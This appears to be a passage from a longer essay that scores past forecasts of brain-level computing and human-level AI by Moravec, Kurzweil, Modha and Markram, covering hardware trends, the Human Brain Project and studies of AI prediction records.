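The last two estimates start from the retina, because researchers knew what it does and had written programs that do something similar. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), Moravec says that the optic nerve has a million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The figure in his 1988 book *Mind Children* was lower because he had scaled up by the number of neurons. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

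Moravec's only independent check of his estimate used chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, since nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

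Moravec's hardware predictions have held up very well. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10¹³ operations per second. In 2017 NVIDIA sold a graphics card for $699 that performed about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Its fastest gaming card of 2025 performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and went on sale at $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. That price doesn't include the rest of the computer, but Moravec's deadline was 2030.

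He was wrong about memory. He estimated that the brain stores one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, and expected computers to keep their traditional ratio of about one byte of memory for each instruction per second. The 2025 card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain. The price of processing fell much faster than the price of memory.

Whether 10¹⁴ is enough for a brain's work is harder to judge. *Parameter vs Synapse*, a forum post, objects that Moravec compared the retina with hand-written code, which can be far more efficient than a network that learns the same task. Carlsmith's estimates from networks trained to predict the retina's output are 100 to a million times higher. Moravec did say that his figure was for "very efficient programs" that imitate about a thousand neurons at a time. But current AI systems suggest that he was not far off. By the rough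 estimate given earlier, Kimi K3 needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, although storing the model would take many graphics cards.

Moravec's dates for machine abilities have proved much less accurate. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that general-purpose robots would have a reptile's skills by 2010, learn like small mammals by 2020, rehearse actions mentally like monkeys by 2030 and reason like people by 2040. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he still expected human-sized robots with the mind of a lizard to be dusting, delivering packages and taking out the rubbish by 2010. The small robot vacuum cleaner he had imagined as an early step reached shops in 2002, but the general household robot had not arrived by 2010.

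Moravec also got the order wrong. He put reasoning last because reasoning programs could work only with small amounts of clean information prepared by people, and he thought they would need a robot's model of its surroundings before they could reason about the real world. Language models learned about the world from text instead, and before household robots became common, one proved a conjecture that had stood since 1991. He also failed to predict the method, and in 1991 listed neural networks among several fads that had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled. By 1998 he expected learning to matter more. He described large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would learn from huge training sets and pass the results to every copy of the robot. Companies now train and distribute AI in much this way, except that a training run can use more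 than 10,000 chips.

Moravec also said he would be proved wrong if robots had as much computing power as a brain but still lacked some human or animal skill, because something other than power must then be missing. By his own estimate, that test began around 2025. The skills that remain difficult will count against him only if they stay difficult for a good while, since programmers have had very little time with cheap machines that fast.

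### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, twenty times Carlsmith's best guess. In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural-network chips performed about 2 × 10⁹ connection calculations per second. If the speed available at that price doubled every year, 23 doublings would multiply it by 8.4 million, bringing it by 2020 to roughly his estimate for the brain.

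| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer performs 10¹² calculations per second | 2009 | Graphics cards did so in 2008 |
| A supercomputer matches the brain's speed | About 2010 | 2012–2013 |
| A $4,000 device matches the brain's speed | 2019 | About 200 times too slow |
| Household robots are reliable and everywhere | 2019 | Wrong |
| Tools can scan an entire human brain | 2020–2025 | Not at the level of single neurons |
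| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |

Kurzweil's predicted price for 2019 is $4,000 in the chapter on that year but $1,000 in the book's table of contents. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, tests the higher price against an Apple desktop computer that cost more than $10,000 and performed about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, roughly 1,800 times slower than he predicted. This comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because graphics cards provided much cheaper computation. His $4,000 was worth about $6,000 in 2019, enough to buy cards that together performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, still 200 times slower than he predicted.

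Most of that gap comes from the growth rate. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that computing per dollar doubles about every 16 months and that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. He presents this as proof that progress is on schedule, but that rate gives only about 17 doublings between 1997 and 2020, which leaves computers about 50 times slower than the 1999 forecast required. The size of the miss also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. By Carlsmith's best guess, the 2019 prediction missed by a factor of about ten, and Kurzweil himself noted that other estimates were up to a thousand times lower than his.

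Kurzweil had already reduced his forecast by 2005. In his 1999 book, he predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, gives 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s, which is 200 times less.

The 2005 book also gave 2045 as the date of the Singularity, when Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence enormously. He put the combined computing power of all human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing and $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second, one year's new machines match all human brains. By the mid-2040s, with $1,000 buying 10²⁶, they would have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil gives no reason why the upheaval should wait for the factor of a billion. The date could as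 easily have been the early 2030s, so the arithmetic gives little support for 2045.

Kurzweil's predictions have been weakest on brain science. He accepted that fast hardware was not enough and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region computes and copying it. He argued that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling every year and that researchers quickly turned new data into working models. In an interview published in Computerwoche, he called it conservative to expect a very accurate simulation of every brain region by the late 2020s. His 1999 book had been more cautious, predicting that fewer than half of the regions would be decoded by 2029. Ganapati's *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020* reported an even earlier date, but another copy of the article gives 2030, so 2020 may be a reporting error. *'Human'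 machines*, a 1999 review in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes his forecast that tools would be able to scan a whole human brain by 2020 to 2025.

Brain measurement has improved much more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of neural activity carried about 100 times as much data in 2025 as in 2008. Doubling every year, as Kurzweil predicted for resolution, would have given a factor of 130,000. Data volume and resolution are not quite the same measure, but the gap is too large for that to explain. The largest human brain sample that anyone has mapped synapse by synapse is still about a cubic millimetre.

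Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks much better. He predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said he had "consistently said 2029", and he repeated the date in 2024. Jones and Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character. Kurzweil also has a bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which has much stricter rules, including two-hour interviews, and has not yet been settled.

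Kurzweil's 1999 prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029 was far earlier than most experts expected, and the date is now within a year of the Metaculus forecast for general AI. He deserves credit for that, and for expecting neural networks to take up most of the world's computation. But he expected the software to come from deciphering the brain's regions. Developers instead trained networks on text while those regions remained undeciphered. If a machine does pass in 2029, his date will have been right even though one of his two main arguments for it was wrong.

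### Modha's cortex

Modha's forecast concerned only simulations. *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*, published in November 2009 by Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues on Modha's team, describes two simulations on Dawn, a supercomputer with 147,456 processors at a US weapons laboratory. The one with more neurons had 1.6 billion point neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has, and ran hundreds of times slower than real time. The team projected from the growth of supercomputers that simulating a network on the scale of the human cortex at close to real time would become possible by about 2019. This would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 4 petabytes of memory.

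Markram objected to the comparison with a cat in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer, which *IEEE Spectrum* published. He complained that the model's neurons were single points without branches or realistic channels, that the simulation was not close to an ant's brain in complexity, and that it was unethical to let the public believe IBM had simulated a cat's brain. The paper claimed only to exceed the scale of a cat's cortex, which it did. But IBM publicised the result as a step towards a computer that worked like a brain, and most readers could not have known how little they could infer from the number of neurons. Markram was right on that point, though he had an interest in the dispute, because his own project simulated far fewer neurons in far more detail.

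In 2012, Modha's team at IBM went further, simulating 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, then one of the world's two fastest supercomputers. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. It had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with about 10,000 in the human cortex. It tested the design for TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM unveiled in 2014. Having learned from the earlier dispute, the team stated that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

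The hardware projection was about three years too early. In 2022, Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. The Digital Brain simulation reached 86 billion neurons in 2024, but it had under a third of the neocortex's synapses and ran slower than real time. The projection contained no claim about brain science or AI.

### Markram's ten years

Four months before the letter to IBM, Markram made a much bolder forecast of his own. In a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it within 10 years". If the project succeeded, he said, it would send a hologram to the conference to talk to the audience.

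Markram's evidence was the Blue Brain Project's model of a small column of rat cortex, with about 10,000 neurons. Simulating one neuron took about as much computation as a laptop could provide, so the column needed the equivalent of 10,000 laptops. The human brain has about 9 million times as many neurons as that column. If computers doubled in speed every year, they would be about 1,000 times faster after ten years, which is still about 9,000 times too slow. The hardware would have been inadequate even with a complete wiring diagram, which nobody had begun to make.

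In 2013 the European Commission nevertheless chose the Human Brain Project, led by Markram, as one of two flagship research programmes. The grant was one of the largest in the history of neuroscience, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years. The plan was to combine what neuroscientists knew into a simulation of the human brain, and to develop the computers to run it.

Many neuroscientists objected that nobody knew enough about the brain for such a simulation to teach them anything. In 2014 the project's leaders dropped a group of cognitive neuroscientists from its core plans, and the dispute became public. In July more than 150 researchers sent the Commission an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened to boycott the project. Several hundred more signed later. In March 2015 a mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head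 of Forschungszentrum Jülich, agreed with much of the criticism. The project dissolved the three-person committee through which Markram had run it, and Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich, became the project's scientific leader the following year.

After that the project focused less on simulating a whole brain and more on shared tools. It ended in September 2023, having cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. Writing in *Nature* that year, Naddaf credited it with detailed three-dimensional maps of the brain's regions, better neuromorphic computers, and models of individual patients' brains that surgeons were testing for planning epilepsy operations. Naddaf also reported that the project never simulated a whole human brain, and quoted one of its members, Yves Frégnac, who called its output fragmented. The shared data and tools are still available through EBRAINS,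 a European research service.

Markram's forecast failed on both hardware and brain science. The largest Blue Brain model of rat cortex has about one twenty-thousandth as many neurons as a person. Machines that could hold a conversation with an audience, as his hologram was supposed to, did arrive about three years after his deadline, but they were language models and did not simulate biological neurons.

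The maps and patient models are useful without a simulated brain, so less of the money was wasted than the failed forecast suggests. But the episode shows how people can commit to a date that the evidence doesn't support when funding depends on it. Moravec wasn't competing for a project when he predicted 2030, and he could revise his numbers freely, whereas Markram had made a public promise and then had to lead a consortium of more than a hundred institutions towards it.

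### Studies of many predictions

These four are famous partly because they were bold, so they are a poor sample of forecasters in general. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study the whole record, using a volunteer-compiled database of predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. They found 95 that gave a date for its arrival. Experts and non-experts alike most often chose a date 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed.

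Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding that experts and non-experts predict alike to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. This dataset therefore no longer supports the popular claim that experts' predictions are no different from anyone else's, though the error does not show that experts predict well.

The 15 to 25 year interval is weaker evidence than people often claim that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check. It was the most common interval, but it may not have included most predictions. The database also contains statements that people chose to make in public, and someone who expects AI in 20 years has much more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in 200. The cluster at 20 years could therefore reflect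 who speaks up, even if the average researcher's view is quite different.

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking everyone in a chosen group, and their predicted dates have not stayed a fixed number of years away. In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast for machines that could do every task went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, so it came 21 years closer in seven years.

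The four forecasters don't fit the pattern either. Moravec's date was 10 years ahead in 1974, for an Apollo-scale project he imagined, and about 40 years ahead in 1988, for a $1,000 computer. Kurzweil never moved his date for human-level AI, so it was 30 years ahead in 1999 and 5 years ahead in 2024. Modha and Markram each estimated that a machine they wanted to build was ten years away.

A forecast of 20 years can also turn out to be right. Someone who made one in 2010 was predicting 2030, which is now the median on Metaculus. The predictions that failed were the early ones. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases, beginning with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name. Its organisers expected ten scientists to make significant progress in one summer on problems such as language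 and abstract thought, which took decades. They were among the best-informed people on the subject, but they had no earlier attempts from which to judge how hard the problems were. Another case is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s that the methods of the day would not produce general intelligence. He was right about those methods, although he was an outsider and many AI researchers dismissed him. The study's conclusion was that experts had been too confident, and that forecasts based on an explicit model deserved more trust than those based on judgment alone.

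Kurzweil, another of the five, is the easiest forecaster to score because he made well over a hundred dated claims in one book. He graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade a similar set, and they judged fewer than half to be true. The difference came largely from vague wording, since graders can disagree about whether a technology is "common". When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the predictions about 2019, volunteers judged more than half to be false. Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same year from the same trends, but he did noticeably worse at twenty years than at ten.
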